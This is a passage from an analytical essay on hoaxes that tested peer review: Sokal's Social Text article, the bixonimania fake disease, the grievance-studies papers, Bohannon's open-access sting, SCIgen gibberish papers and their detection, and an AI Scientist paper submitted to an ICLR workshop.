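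The other co-editor, Andrew Ross, posted an account of the decision to an academic mailing list on 7 May 1996, and Windward (1996), in *Re: Sokal article*, forwarded it to another. Ross explained that the article had arrived unsolicited from somebody the editors did not know. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the notes, but he resisted, saying that scientists expected full documentation. The editors judged him a difficult author and neither accepted nor rejected the article. Some months later they planned a special issue on the "Science Wars", the quarrel between scientists and scholars who study science as a social activity, and decided that it could include Sokal's article.

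None of the changes Ross mentions concerned whether the physics was right. The cuts might have made the hoax harder to detect. The editors most wanted to shorten the footnotes, and Robbins admitted in *On Being Hoaxed*, a 1996 draft for the magazine *Tikkun*, that they had missed "the telltale jokes hidden in the footnotes".

Sokal's manuscript is dated November 1994, and the issue containing it appeared in spring 1996. Individual editors may have read the article in a hurry, but the journal had more than a year to ask a physicist to read it, so a deadline can't explain why nobody did.

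### The editors' defence

Ross stated that the editors found the article "a little hokey" and its postmodern theory out of date, and would have rejected it if a humanist or social scientist had written it. He said they took it for a working scientist's sincere attempt to find support for his field in philosophy, and thought it might interest readers as an example of how physicists approach such questions. He added that *Social Text* was as much a journal of political opinion as an academic one, and that its aims were very different from those of a scientific journal.

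In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal answered that these explanations, if true, "may be more damning than the incident itself". He also said that parts of the editors' chronology conflicted with letters and emails he had kept, but gave no details. Franco Moretti, a professor of comparative literature, explained in *Lingua Franca* why the defence made matters worse. In his reading, the editors published Sokal because a scientist seemed to endorse their kind of work, so they did not care whether his physics made sense.

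The defence has some merit. A magazine can reasonably print a weak essay because of who wrote it, much as a newspaper prints letters it disagrees with. But Ross says the editors presumed that readers would take the article as an outsider's peculiar view. Most of the journal's readers couldn't check the physics either, and they had some reason to think that someone had checked it. Robbins conceded within months that the editors should have shown the article to a physicist.

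He still maintained that it contained a real argument. As evidence, he quoted a *Newsweek* report that scientists accept that an electron in an atom has no definite position until an observer measures it. This is a serious position in physics, and Sokal had quoted Heisenberg and Bohr to similar effect. On the usual view, however, a machine can do the measuring, so the behaviour of electrons does not support the claim the article needed, that society constructs physical reality.

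The literary theorist Stanley Fish raised a different objection in the *New York Times*. He argued that scholars have to take one another's reports on trust, and that Sokal had abused that trust. Boghossian and Nagel agreed that referees usually cannot verify experimental results, but replied that Sokal had reported no experiment. He had offered an interpretation of published theories, and a competent reader could tell from the text alone that his arguments failed, whether or not he believed them. Their reply seems right, and it distinguishes this hoax from frauds that use invented data.

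### The author's standing in place of a check

By their own account, the editors found the article awkward, dated and overloaded with notes, although reports of the affair often suggest that they noticed nothing wrong. They published it anyway because they thought these were the harmless faults of a physicist writing about postmodern philosophy, so Sokal's clumsy writing made him more convincing. Ross writes that one might expect a physicist to approach the subject this way, with an "armada of footnotes to ease his sense of vulnerability".

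Steve Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, made a similar mistake. In his letter to *Lingua Franca*, he admitted that he had not spotted the hoax at first. He had thought that Sokal fell for ideas physicists and philosophers had discussed a century earlier because he knew too little about the history of physics. Fuller's criticism was intelligent, but he assumed that Sokal meant what he wrote.

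The physics got even less scrutiny, because the only physicist known to have dealt with the article was its author. The editors relied on his profession when they should have got a referee's report. In the planted-error trials, by contrast, most reviewers were qualified to find the errors they missed. Sokal said that any competent physicist or mathematician, or even an undergraduate in either subject, would have recognised the spoof. His claim is easy to believe, though nobody tested it.

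It is harder to judge how much the conclusion's appeal mattered. Sokal was sure that the editors liked the article because they liked its conclusion. Robbins partly agreed, writing in *On Being Hoaxed* that they had let it pass as "philosophically and stylistically awkward but politically convenient". He added that few scientists critical of the scientific establishment approached the journal. Ross, by contrast, insisted that postmodern theory no longer interested the journal much. The two accounts are compatible, since the editors may have cared little for the philosophy and still been glad to have a physicist on their side.

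Sokal called his experiment "admittedly uncontrolled". For a comparison like Mahoney's or Okike's, he would have had to send similar journals the same article under a literary scholar's name, or an equally nonsensical version that defended the authority of science. The closest evidence for the first comparison is Ross's statement that the editors would have rejected the article from a humanist, but he said this only after the hoax was revealed, when the editors had every reason to play down their enthusiasm.

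### An invented eye disease

Peer review played a part in the bixonimania case of 2024 to 2026. A researcher posted two preprints, which are manuscripts that authors put online without waiting for peer review, about a nonexistent eye disease called bixonimania. The preprints were plainly fake, but chatbots still repeated the invention. *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, then published an article that cited the hoax, and retracted the article in March 2026.

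The fake disease did not pass peer review in the way a hoax paper does, because no referee approved the preprints. Only the *Cureus* article went through review, and its referees were judging a manuscript that cited the invented disease among its sources, not the preprints themselves. The chatbots' answers are evidence about the chatbots, not about peer review, since no expert read the answers before users did.

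The reviewers missed a citation to a source that apparently nobody had read. The researchers who cited the source are the first people responsible, because they chose it and vouched for it. The citation alone doesn't show whether they got it from a chatbot or found the preprints another way, or how much harm the reviewers' mistake did. An article may still be sound if it mentions a nonexistent disease only in passing, but not if its argument depends on the disease.

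Looking up the sources would have exposed this hoax, though not Sokal's, because his references were genuine. Anyone who opened the preprints could have seen that they were fake, even without special knowledge of eyes. But referees seldom open every reference. If a manuscript cites 40 works and each takes three minutes to find and skim, checking them all takes two hours, a large part of the time that a volunteer has for the whole review. A referee could save most of that time by opening only the sources for claims that are both unfamiliar and important, such as the existence of a disease that a specialist has never heard of.

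The AI reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had similar trouble with altered citations. A reference can make a false statement look already checked, both to people and to software.

### What a single case can establish

When Sokal revealed the hoax in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, he wrote that his experiment showed that some fashionable parts of the American academic left "have been getting intellectually lazy". He claimed much less in a later essay on what the affair does and does not prove. There he wrote that the mere publication of his parody proves only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" neglected their duty by publishing an article on quantum physics that they could not understand, without asking anybody who could. In his view, it does not show that cultural studies is nonsense or that intellectual standards in the field are generally lax.

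The later version is better. A single acceptance refutes the claim that no serious journal would print such an article. It is weak evidence of what other journals would do, because the same result could have come from a field in which one editor in twenty would have accepted the article or from one in which nearly all would have. Sokal also picked his target and wrote the article to suit it. The bixonimania case has the same limit. One reviewed article is known to have cited the disease, but nobody knows how many manuscripts cited it and had the reference removed after a referee looked it up.

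A single case can, however, show how a failure happened, often in more detail than a trial with hundreds of reviewers. The three medical trials showed how many errors reviewers left out of their reports, but rarely why. Ross and Robbins described what the editors thought of the article, what they asked Sokal to change and why they relented. Their memories may be selective, and Sokal disputed some of the dates, but both men admitted things that reflected badly on them.

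To prevent another hoax, an editor needs to know how the last one was accepted. *Social Text* could have sent Sokal's article to a physicist, and *Cureus* could have checked the sources cited for a disease that no textbook mentions. Both precautions take little enough effort to be worthwhile even if such failures are rare. To find out how rare they are, a hoaxer would have to submit papers to many journals and report the rejections too, as the later grievance-studies project set out to do.

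## Hoaxes submitted to many journals

Reports of two hoaxes give the number of attempts as well as the successes. In 2013 the science journalist John Bohannon reported that he had sent versions of a flawed cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, which make their articles free to read, and that 157 had accepted it. Many of the 304 showed no sign of having reviewed it. In 2017 and 2018 three critics of gender studies and related fields wrote 20 papers that they considered absurd, and journals accepted seven. Reviewers criticised most of the accepted papers at length before approving them.

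### Twenty papers on gender, race and sexuality

James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian coined the term "grievance studies" for gender studies, critical race theory, fat studies and other fields that, in their view, put political complaints ahead of truth. They described their hoax project in October 2018 in the online magazine Areo, which Pluckrose edited. They wanted to know whether respected journals in these fields would publish obvious hoaxes and, if not, what the journals would publish.

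Lindsay and Boghossian had tried something similar in 2017, with a paper claiming that the concept of the penis causes climate change. The journal that published it charged authors a fee and had low standards, so the two later conceded that its acceptance proved little about gender studies. According to Lagerspetz (2020), a sociologist at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, they had first failed to place it in a gender-studies journal.

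The trio set three rules for the new project: they would submit almost entirely to ranked journals, never pay to publish, and admit the hoax if an editor or reviewer asked about it. They started each paper from a conclusion they found ludicrous or unethical, then searched the published literature for support. Like Sokal, they cited only real works. They wrote the 20 papers in ten months and had to stop early when journalists became suspicious. By then, the papers had fared as follows.

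| Status when the project ended | Papers |
|---|---|
| Accepted and published online | 4 |
| Accepted but not yet published | 3 |
| Revised and awaiting a decision | 2 |
| Under first review | 1 |
| Rejected or returned for changes, with no time to resubmit | 4 |
| Retired as beyond repair | 6 |

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Lagerspetz reconstructed the project from the manuscripts and correspondence on its website, and found 19 manuscripts, 28 submissions and 21 final decisions. Lindsay later mentioned on Twitter that there had been 48 submissions, which seem to include early attempts missing from the website.

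| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Papers either accepted or retired | 13 | 54% |
| All papers written | 20 | 35% |
| Final decisions by journals | 21 | 33% |
| Submissions on the website | 28 | 25% |
| Submissions according to Lindsay | 48 | 15% |

The trio estimated that at least ten papers, and probably twelve, would eventually have been accepted. That is a guess, but it would be unfair to count papers without a final decision as failures. One in three final decisions was an acceptance, which is probably the best guide to how a single journal would respond. An author who keeps resubmitting has a better chance, since a paper needs only one journal to accept it. For example, reviewers for *Men and Masculinities* had some praise for a paper on the restaurant chain Hooters, but the journal's editor rejected it. *Sex Roles* later published it.

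### How the papers improved

According to the trio, none of their first papers reached reviewers, and four of the six papers they retired never got past an editor. They had publicly predicted that some highly regarded gender-studies journals would publish something like their paper on the penis and climate change. By November 2017 they had concluded that no such journal would, and they admitted that "we were wrong".

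They then studied the fields' literature, followed reviewers' advice and wrote papers that looked more like ordinary work. The share of papers that editors sent out for review rose to 94%.

Lagerspetz counted 37 reviews of 11 manuscripts, though the trio's list shows reviews for at least 15. The reviews Lagerspetz counted averaged 1,037 words and included 97 suggestions for further reading in total. One manuscript went through six reviews before the journal accepted it, and one of its reviewers remarked that the revisions were unusually conscientious.

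Some of the reviewers' advice was good. In a paper for *Porn Studies*, four men had supposedly watched 2,328 hours of pornography in a year and taken a psychological test before and after each session. A reviewer told the trio to remove the statistics because a quantitative analysis of four people makes no sense. The trio had meant to test whether a journal would let them override ambiguous statistics with a politically welcome interpretation. They largely dropped this idea in the next draft, which was harder to recognise as a hoax.

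Reviewers help authors by pointing out faults because they assume that authors want to do honest work. Dishonest authors can use the same comments to hide the faults, and reviewers cannot easily withhold comments from them. The planted-error trials could not show this effect because the manuscript was not revised in response to the reviews.

Lagerspetz concludes that the project ended up testing how quickly three people trained in mathematics, philosophy and history could learn to write for neighbouring fields. The website has only the final version of each paper, so readers can't easily tell how much of the original absurdity survived revision. Lindsay told Times Higher Education (*‘Grievance studies’ hoax*, 2018) that most people could write such papers fairly easily once they had learned the rules. He thinks this counts against the fields. But newcomers can also learn to write a passable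 paper in a sound field if experts send them pages of advice, although in some sciences they would need years of training first.

### The dog-park paper

The best-known of the seven appeared in *Gender, Place and Culture*, a leading journal of feminist geography. Its supposed author, Helen Wilson of the Portland Ungendering Research Initiative, claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours in three dog parks in Portland, Oregon, watching how owners reacted when one dog mounted another. The main result, according to the opinion magazine Merion West, was that owners stepped in 97% of the time when the dog being mounted was male, but only 32% of the time when it was female.

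Wilson, her institute and all her observations were fictitious. From these invented observations, the trio argued that dog parks are "rape-condoning spaces" that reveal human attitudes to sexual violence, and that dog training offers lessons for reforming men. One reviewer called the paper "incredibly innovative, rich in analysis". The editor chose it as one of twelve lead articles to mark the journal's 25th anniversary.

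A reviewer could not have known from the manuscript that nobody had watched the dogs. The trio say the data were obviously preposterous, since Wilson claimed to have examined the genitals of almost 10,000 dogs. Geoff Cole, a cognitive scientist at the University of Essex, replies in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time* (2021) that this comes to about ten dogs an hour, which few scientists would find hard to believe. He also points to a real study of dogs' mating behaviour that took 12 months. The 97% figure is more suspicious, because people rarely behave so uniformly.

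According to Lagerspetz, the reviewers asked for more detail about the methods, and the trio described the imaginary fieldwork more fully in the next version. The trio say that neither the reviewers nor the editors asked to see the data, though reviewers seldom ask for it.

Anyone reading the paper could assess its argument, though not whether its data were real. Even real counts would have shown only that owners treat the two situations differently. Owners might do this for many reasons, and a count of interventions can't show that any of them concerns violence against women. The reviewers accepted the interpretation anyway. Their approval is therefore evidence that they were too generous to a weak argument, but only weak evidence that they are bad at spotting invented data.

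Fabricated data may have helped some of the papers get accepted. Cole thinks journals are keen to publish surprising observations however the author explains them. By his count, five of the 20 papers contained fabricated data. Journals accepted three of those five, compared with four of the other 15, and had not decided on the other two when the project stopped. The difference could easily be due to chance in so small a group, but it means nobody can say whether the dog-park paper succeeded because of its conclusion or its data.

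The paper also ended the project. In July 2018 a Twitter account that exposes weak scholarship drew attention to it. Journalists looked for Wilson and her institute and found no trace of either, and the journal asked her to prove her identity. Lagerspetz takes this as a sign that scrutiny continues after publication and that fraud usually comes to light eventually. In this case the scrutiny began because strangers found the paper ridiculous, and a dull paper with equally false data would probably have attracted less attention.

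Portland State University, Boghossian's employer, found that he had conducted human-subjects research on journal editors and reviewers without ethics approval. A university committee also called the dog-park paper an "unambiguous example of research data fabrication". The trio reply in Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* that asking reviewers for consent would make it impossible to audit them, and that rules against fabrication are meant for researchers who never intend to reveal it.

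### Did the conclusions get the papers accepted?

The trio claim that in these fields "almost any politically fashionable thing" can get published if the author cites the right literature. They do not claim that all scholars in them are corrupt, or that peer review fails elsewhere. But even this limited claim implies that political fashion helped the papers get accepted, and to support that, they needed to show that similar papers with unfashionable conclusions would have done worse.

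All 20 papers, including the six the hoaxers gave up on, were meant to flatter the views they attributed to the fields. A welcome conclusion was therefore not enough to get a paper accepted, and because no paper had an unwelcome one, the project can't show whether it was necessary. Lagerspetz similarly argues that without a comparison group from other fields, it is impossible to say whether these journals are easier to deceive than others.

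The trio answered this objection by citing, as Cole quotes them, the "logistical problem of producing rigorous scholarship" for other disciplines, which takes months. This is a fair reason for not hoaxing chemistry journals, for example, but a comparison within the same fields would have taken much less work. They could have kept the invented data on dogs and changed the discussion section so that the results counted against the idea of rape culture, then sent each version to half of a set of similar journals. Mahoney did almost exactly this with behaviourist reviewers in the 1970s.

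The trio give more weight to the reviewers' comments than to the number of acceptances, and the comments support their case better. A reviewer for *Fat Studies* objected to the phrase "final frontier" because it implied colonial expansion and genocide. The *Porn Studies* reviewer warned the supposedly male authors that their article might become "mansplaining". Even without a control group, these comments show that some reviewers applied political standards. But the trio chose which comments to quote in their essay, and reviewers often begin with praise even when they recommend rejection. One reviewer for *Feminist Theory* was "extremely sympathetic to this article's argument and its political positioning" and still advised against publishing it.

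Lagerspetz also compared the journals' impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. The journals that accepted a paper averaged 0.89, and those that rejected one averaged 1.58. More prestigious journals tend to reject more papers of every kind, so this difference doesn't show that they were better at recognising hoaxes.

### What the accepted papers contained

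A hoax shows that reviewers overlooked an absurdity only if the absurdity was in the manuscript they read. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, Cole (2023) compared the papers with the three hoaxers' later descriptions of them and found the descriptions more outrageous. Journalists had mostly repeated the descriptions.

| Paper | Later description | What Cole found in the text |
|---|---|---|
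| Dog park | Men should be trained like dogs, with something like electric collars | The training is "purely metaphorical", and men may be "metaphorically 'shocked'" |
| Fat bodybuilding | Presents morbid obesity as a healthy choice | "Fat" appears 185 times and "morbid obesity" never |
| Hooters | Treats men's attraction to women as a problem | Customers make crude and threatening sexual remarks about waitresses |
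| Feminist *Mein Kampf* | A section of Hitler's book with a few words swapped | Two plagiarism checkers found a similarity of 0.2% and zero |

The claim about *Mein Kampf* attracted the most publicity. Lindsay said in an interview that the trio had taken a chapter on what the Nazi party expected of its members and replaced "our movement" with "intersectional feminism". Cole found that phrase only four times in the accepted paper, never as a substitute in one of Hitler's sentences. The two texts share a few general ideas, such as the idea that a movement must not settle for half-measures. His search for matching phrases would miss a close paraphrase, so he may understate the resemblance. But if the reviewers saw only a paraphrase with the hatred removed, their approval is weak evidence that they would tolerate Hitler's ideas.

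Cole makes the same point about a paper that no journal accepted. It was said to recommend chaining white students to the classroom floor, but the text suggests "inviting" students to sit on the floor or wear light chains, and says they may decline. The trio report that reviewers did not object to this. The milder wording makes the reviewers' silence less shocking but does not quite excuse it, since many teachers would still think the idea terrible.

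Cole suggests that the trio wrote their essay in a hurry and misremembered their own papers, though he calls this speculative and does not accuse them of lying. He also disputes their boast of writing a paper every thirteen days. Pluckrose estimated that together they worked about 155 hours a week on the project. They also did no real fieldwork, which would have taken months or years.

By then the trio had changed their position on what the papers were. *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated* (Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian, 2021) agrees with an earlier article by Cole that the project should not be understood as a set of hoaxes, and that the journal should reinstate the fat-bodybuilding paper it had retracted. The trio still defend their methods. As Cole summarises their account, only the failed early papers were real hoaxes, while the later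 ones imitated what the fields already published. Cole objects that shortly after revealing the project, they wrote an article explaining "why we hoaxed journals".

If the later papers were typical of their fields, it is unsurprising that reviewers accepted them, and the acceptances don't show that typical work in these fields is bad. The trio would need a separate argument for that. Alison Phipps, a professor of gender studies, acknowledged that some of the papers were outlandish, but wrote in Times Higher Education that others simply rested on premises the trio disliked.

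Cole says the trio should have tested whether other people found their ideas ludicrous. He and a colleague showed 400 adults a one-sentence summary of the fat-bodybuilding paper, and only 9.8% chose the answer "this is ludicrous". Most agreed with the summary. The survey is a weak defence of the paper, because people can agree with a summary without checking the argument or evidence behind it. But it does show that the trio could not simply assume other people would find their ideas absurd.

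### Bohannon's cancer paper

Bohannon planted errors that any competent biologist should recognise. In Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), he explains that he wrote one template, in which molecule X from lichen species Y inhibits the growth of cancer cell Z. A computer program filled in the names from a database, so every journal got a different paper with the same scientific content. The author was always a fictitious researcher at a fictitious institute.

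He described the errors, all of them visible in the manuscript, in his *Science* article *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013). The main graph was supposed to show that larger doses of the molecule slowed the cancer cells more, but the effect was the same at every dose. The treated cells had also received a lot of alcohol, which kills cells, while the untreated cells had received none. In a second experiment, cells given the molecule and radiation grew more slowly than cells given no radiation, but radiation alone would explain the difference.

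Bohannon chose 167 publishers from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which is meant to list respectable journals, and 121 from a list of suspected "predatory" publishers kept by the librarian Jeffrey Beall. Another 16 were on both lists. He sent the paper to one journal from each publisher. By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Of the other 49, 29 seemed to be defunct and 20 were still considering the paper.

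Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the hoax paper. This figure depends on the mix of publishers, because by Bohannon's count the acceptance rate was 82% for those on Beall's list and 45% for those in the directory. The 45% is more troubling, since authors and libraries used the directory to find journals they could trust.

Only 106 journals showed any sign of reviewing the paper, and 70% of these accepted it. Most reviews dealt with layout, formatting and language. Reviewers commented on the scientific problems in 36 of the 304 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. If all 36 journals reached a decision, the other 20 rejected the paper.

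| What the journal did | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of review | 83 | 66 |
| Reviewed the paper, named no scientific flaw | 58 | 12 |
| Reviewed the paper, named a scientific flaw | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 157 | 98 |

More than half of the acceptances and two-thirds of the rejections came from journals that apparently had nobody review the paper. Some editors at these journals may have rejected the paper because they saw the flaws themselves, and others because it was outside their subject.

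Reviewers named a flaw at 34% of the journals that reviewed the paper. This is a much worse result than the similar detection rates in the medical trials, because Bohannon counted a journal if its reviewers raised any scientific problem. If the chances of finding each flaw are independent, one reviewer with the average detection rate from the first BMJ paper would find at least one of three flaws 64% of the time. The flaws Bohannon planted were also meant to be obvious.

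In 16 cases, the reviewers found the problem but the editors accepted the paper anyway. After the *Journal of Biochemical and Pharmacological Research* accepted one of the hoax papers, Bohannon's invented author told the editor that the paper was fatally flawed and should be retracted. The editor replied that a correction would be enough.

Other journals were thorough. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, was the only one to point out possible ethical problems, such as the lack of information about the animals used to produce the cells. It checked these points with the fictitious authors before sending the paper to reviewers, and rejected it two weeks later for its poor scientific quality.

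### No subscription journals

Critics objected that Bohannon had tested only open-access journals. Many of these charge authors for each published article, so they lose money when they reject one. Traditional journals earn most of their income from subscriptions, so they have less reason to accept everything. Because the sting included no subscription journals, it can't show whether they would have rejected the paper more often, or whether the fees were to blame.

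Bohannon agreed that this was a limitation. He told Retraction Watch that he had originally planned to include traditional journals, but could not have tested a representative sample because they usually take months to decide, and sometimes more than a year. He also said his article "makes no claim about the comparative quality" of the two kinds of journal. This is a reasonable answer because, unlike the trio's claim about approved conclusions, his main finding that many journals accept a plainly defective paper with little or no review doesn't need a comparison group.

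People on both sides of the open-access debate drew broader conclusions. Michael Eisen, a biologist and advocate of open access, called the result "a general indictment of peer review", according to Physics Today's *Science magazine sting investigation finds widespread abuse in open access publishing*. The result doesn't support so general a claim, because no subscription journal received the paper. In *Keep calm and carry on*, Houghton points out that journals from Sage, Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer accepted the paper, so the failures were not confined to obscure firms. These companies also publish many subscription journals, but those may have different editors and standards.

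### No review and a favourable review

Bohannon's study mainly tested whether journals reviewed papers at all. When a journal accepts a paper without sending it to reviewers, its decision isn't evidence of how well experts read. The result still shows readers that a journal's claim to be peer-reviewed may be false. But his 62% acceptance rate and the miss rates from the planted-error trials measure different failures, so combining them would be a mistake.

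The trio had deliberately excluded journals of this kind by targeting ranked journals and refusing to pay. Lagerspetz found that six of the seven acceptances followed peer review. The exception was a rambling poetic monologue for the *Journal of Poetry Therapy*. Lindsay wrote it in under six hours with the help of a teenage poetry generator, and the journal accepted it without asking for changes. The reviewers' opinions of the other six papers are on record and show that somebody read those papers.

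Those reviewers found faults but mostly treated them as fixable. They asked for clearer structure, more literature and fuller methods, and seldom asked whether the project made sense. The editors of *Social Text* had made a similar mistake with Sokal. Journals that skipped review could have prevented many of Bohannon's acceptances by sending the papers to competent reviewers and heeding their reports. *Gender, Place and Culture* had already done that, so it would have needed reviewers willing to question the paper's premise.

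Bohannon's design is better for comparing journals, because every journal received a paper with the same flaws. The trio wrote 20 different papers and revised them along the way, so a journal that rejected one may have received a worse paper than a journal that accepted another. But their correspondence shows what reviewers thought and how the papers changed in response, which a count of acceptances would have missed.

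## Computer-generated papers that were accepted

Conferences and journals have accepted computer-generated papers since at least 2005. A program can produce a paper in seconds, whereas the hoaxers who targeted gender studies needed ten months to write 20. The early programs combined technical terms at random, so any expert who tried to follow the text would have seen that it was nonsense. Language models now write coherent papers, sometimes about experiments that a computer really ran, so a journal that accepts one has not necessarily missed a flaw.

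### How SCIgen writes a paper

Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the program SCIgen because they were tired of emails from dubious conferences. It took them a week or two, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. On its web page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, they give their aim as "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

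SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, a list of symbols with the possible replacements for each. The program starts with a symbol for the whole paper and replaces it with symbols for the title, the abstract and the sections. It keeps replacing symbols, picking at random when there are several options, until only words are left. Here is an invented grammar for a single sentence.

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
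|---|---|
| SENTENCE | We VERB that THING can be made QUALITY and QUALITY. |
| VERB | confirm, disprove, argue |
| THING | compilers, hash tables, wireless networks, search engines |
| QUALITY | scalable, ambiguous, peer-to-peer, electronic |

One run might produce "We disprove that hash tables can be made ambiguous and electronic." These rules allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192 sentences, which are all grammatical but make sense only by chance.

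"Context-free" means that the options for a symbol do not depend on the words around it, so the program cannot keep to a subject, and a sentence may contradict the one before it. SCIgen's real grammar is much larger and also produces graphs, figures and citations. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes the generated papers as practically indistinguishable from human ones until a competent reader tries to understand them.

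In 2005 the students sent two SCIgen papers to the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy". According to its abstract, without congestion control "the evaluation of web browsers might never have occurred". MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* reports that the organisers accepted it as a "non-reviewed paper", so the acceptance doesn't show that a referee was fooled. The organisers withdrew the invitation once the hoax was public. The students went anyway, with money from 165 donors, and gave three randomly generated talks in the conference hotel.

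### Gibberish in conference proceedings

The students made SCIgen free to download, and other people began to submit its papers without admitting it afterwards. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, searched published work for the program's characteristic vocabulary. Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* (February 2014) reported that he had found SCIgen papers in more than 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. Springer had published 16 of the papers and the IEEE, a large engineering society, more than 100. Both agreed to remove them.

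One paper from a 2013 conference in Chengdu said that its authors would concentrate on "disproving that spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". The conference's website said that reviewers examined every manuscript for its merits and contents. One of the named authors told Nature that he learned of the paper only when the organisers notified his university.

It is unclear who submitted most of these papers, or why. One author claimed to have been testing a conference, but did not answer Labbé's further questions. Richard Van Noorden, who wrote the report, argued in its comments section that the hoaxers can't have been trying to expose weak reviewing, because then they would have revealed the trick.

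A likelier motive is to inflate publication and citation counts. Labbé showed in 2010 how easily this can work. He used SCIgen to write 102 papers by a fictitious scientist, Ike Antkare, and got Google Scholar to list them. Antkare's h-index rose to 94, meaning that 94 of his papers had at least 94 citations each. Most of these citations must have come from the fake papers themselves. By this measure, Antkare was the 21st most cited scientist in the world.

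### A search of the whole literature

Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, then searched more widely for such papers in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021). Their detector relies on a grammar's limited stock of phrases. As *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) explains, it uses search engines to find papers with word sequences that a human author would be very unlikely to write. It can also find papers that SCIgen wrote only in part, according to Globeistan's *Guillaume Cabanac*.

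Anyone can search for fake papers by hand. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers* (2021) suggested searching for lines from one fake paper, such as "The results come from only 7 trial runs, and were not reproducible", to find others.

The detector had a precision of 83.6%, meaning about one in six of the papers it flagged was a false alarm. Precision does not measure how many SCIgen papers the detector missed, so the 243 that Cabanac and Labbé found are a minimum. These came from 19 publishers, which had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34. The publishers still offered the other 197 without warning, and charged for some of them.

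Cabanac and Labbé estimated that SCIgen generated 75 of every million published computing papers. The acceptance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many SCIgen papers conferences rejected. According to figures that St. Cloud State University quotes from a news report, three publishers accounted for 150 of the 243 papers: Trans Tech with 57, Blue Eyes Intelligence Engineering with 54 and Atlantis Press with 39.

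In many of the fake papers, somebody had edited SCIgen's invented bibliography to cite real articles, presumably to raise the citation counts of those articles' authors.

Computer-generated papers continued to appear after the publicity of 2014. In 2015 Springer released SciDetect, a free program that recognises SCIgen papers. Yet Axios' *Publisher retracts computer-generated research papers* (2021) reported that IOP Publishing had to retract five papers that year from a conference series it had published between 2018 and 2020. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* later put the total at more than 280.

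### Papers that probably nobody read

Springer told Nature that reviewers had seen the papers in its proceedings. If so, it is hard to believe that they read them. Reviewers in the planted-error trials had to find a few flaws among pages of sensible text, whereas almost every sentence of a SCIgen paper is nonsense. Even a very inattentive referee who noticed only one nonsensical sentence in ten would have a chance of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, of reading 100 such sentences without noticing any.

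This calculation treats each sentence as an independent chance to notice the nonsense, which overestimates how likely a referee is to catch it. A referee who decides on the first page that the subject is too specialised may excuse everything that follows, as the editors of *Social Text* excused Sokal's clumsy philosophy. Where SCIgen wrote only part of a paper, a referee might also have skimmed that part. Some of the 243 papers may therefore have been read by a real but deferential referee. But a person who cannot follow a single paragraph has not usefully reviewed the paper, and "peer review" at some conferences may not involve a written report at all.

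In 2021 Springer Nature retracted more than 40 papers from the *Arabian Journal of Geosciences*. In one of the retraction notices, which Gizmodo Australia quotes, the publisher called the article "nonsensical" and admitted that the journal had not followed Springer Nature's policy on peer review.

Other papers are only partly nonsensical. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, collected odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise. They suspected that authors had run text through rewriting or translation software. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) explains that such paraphrasing helps plagiarists evade detection.

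The Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had more matches than any other. Its median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, which suggests that its reviewing had become perfunctory. Any engineer would know the term "signal to noise", so these phrases are a sign, nearly as strong as SCIgen's nonsense, that no competent person read the text closely.

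### The AI Scientist

A referee can read a coherent generated paper with care and still reasonably approve it. The best-documented example is the work of The AI Scientist, a system by the Japanese company Sakana AI and university researchers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes how it works. Language models propose a research idea and search the literature for similar work. They write code for the experiments, run it, try to repair it when it fails, and build further experiments on the most promising results. Finally, they plot the data and write the paper.

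Lu and colleagues gave the system the general theme of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025 and had it produce a number of papers. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited reports of methods that had failed. The researchers picked three papers that fitted the theme, had working code and were correctly formatted, and submitted them without changing a word. The organisers had agreed to this and told the reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

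One of the three papers reported that a technique meant to help neural networks generalise had not worked. Its scores of 6, 7 and 6 put it above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two papers fell short. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the researchers withdrew the paper after review, as planned, so the organisers never made a final decision. The organisers could in theory have rejected it, but they told Lu and colleagues that they would most likely have accepted it.

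The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, the most likely result for three papers would be two acceptances, and at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. Only one of the three was accepted, even though people had chosen the best candidates to submit. This is slightly worse than expected for three average submissions, but three papers are too few to show a real difference.

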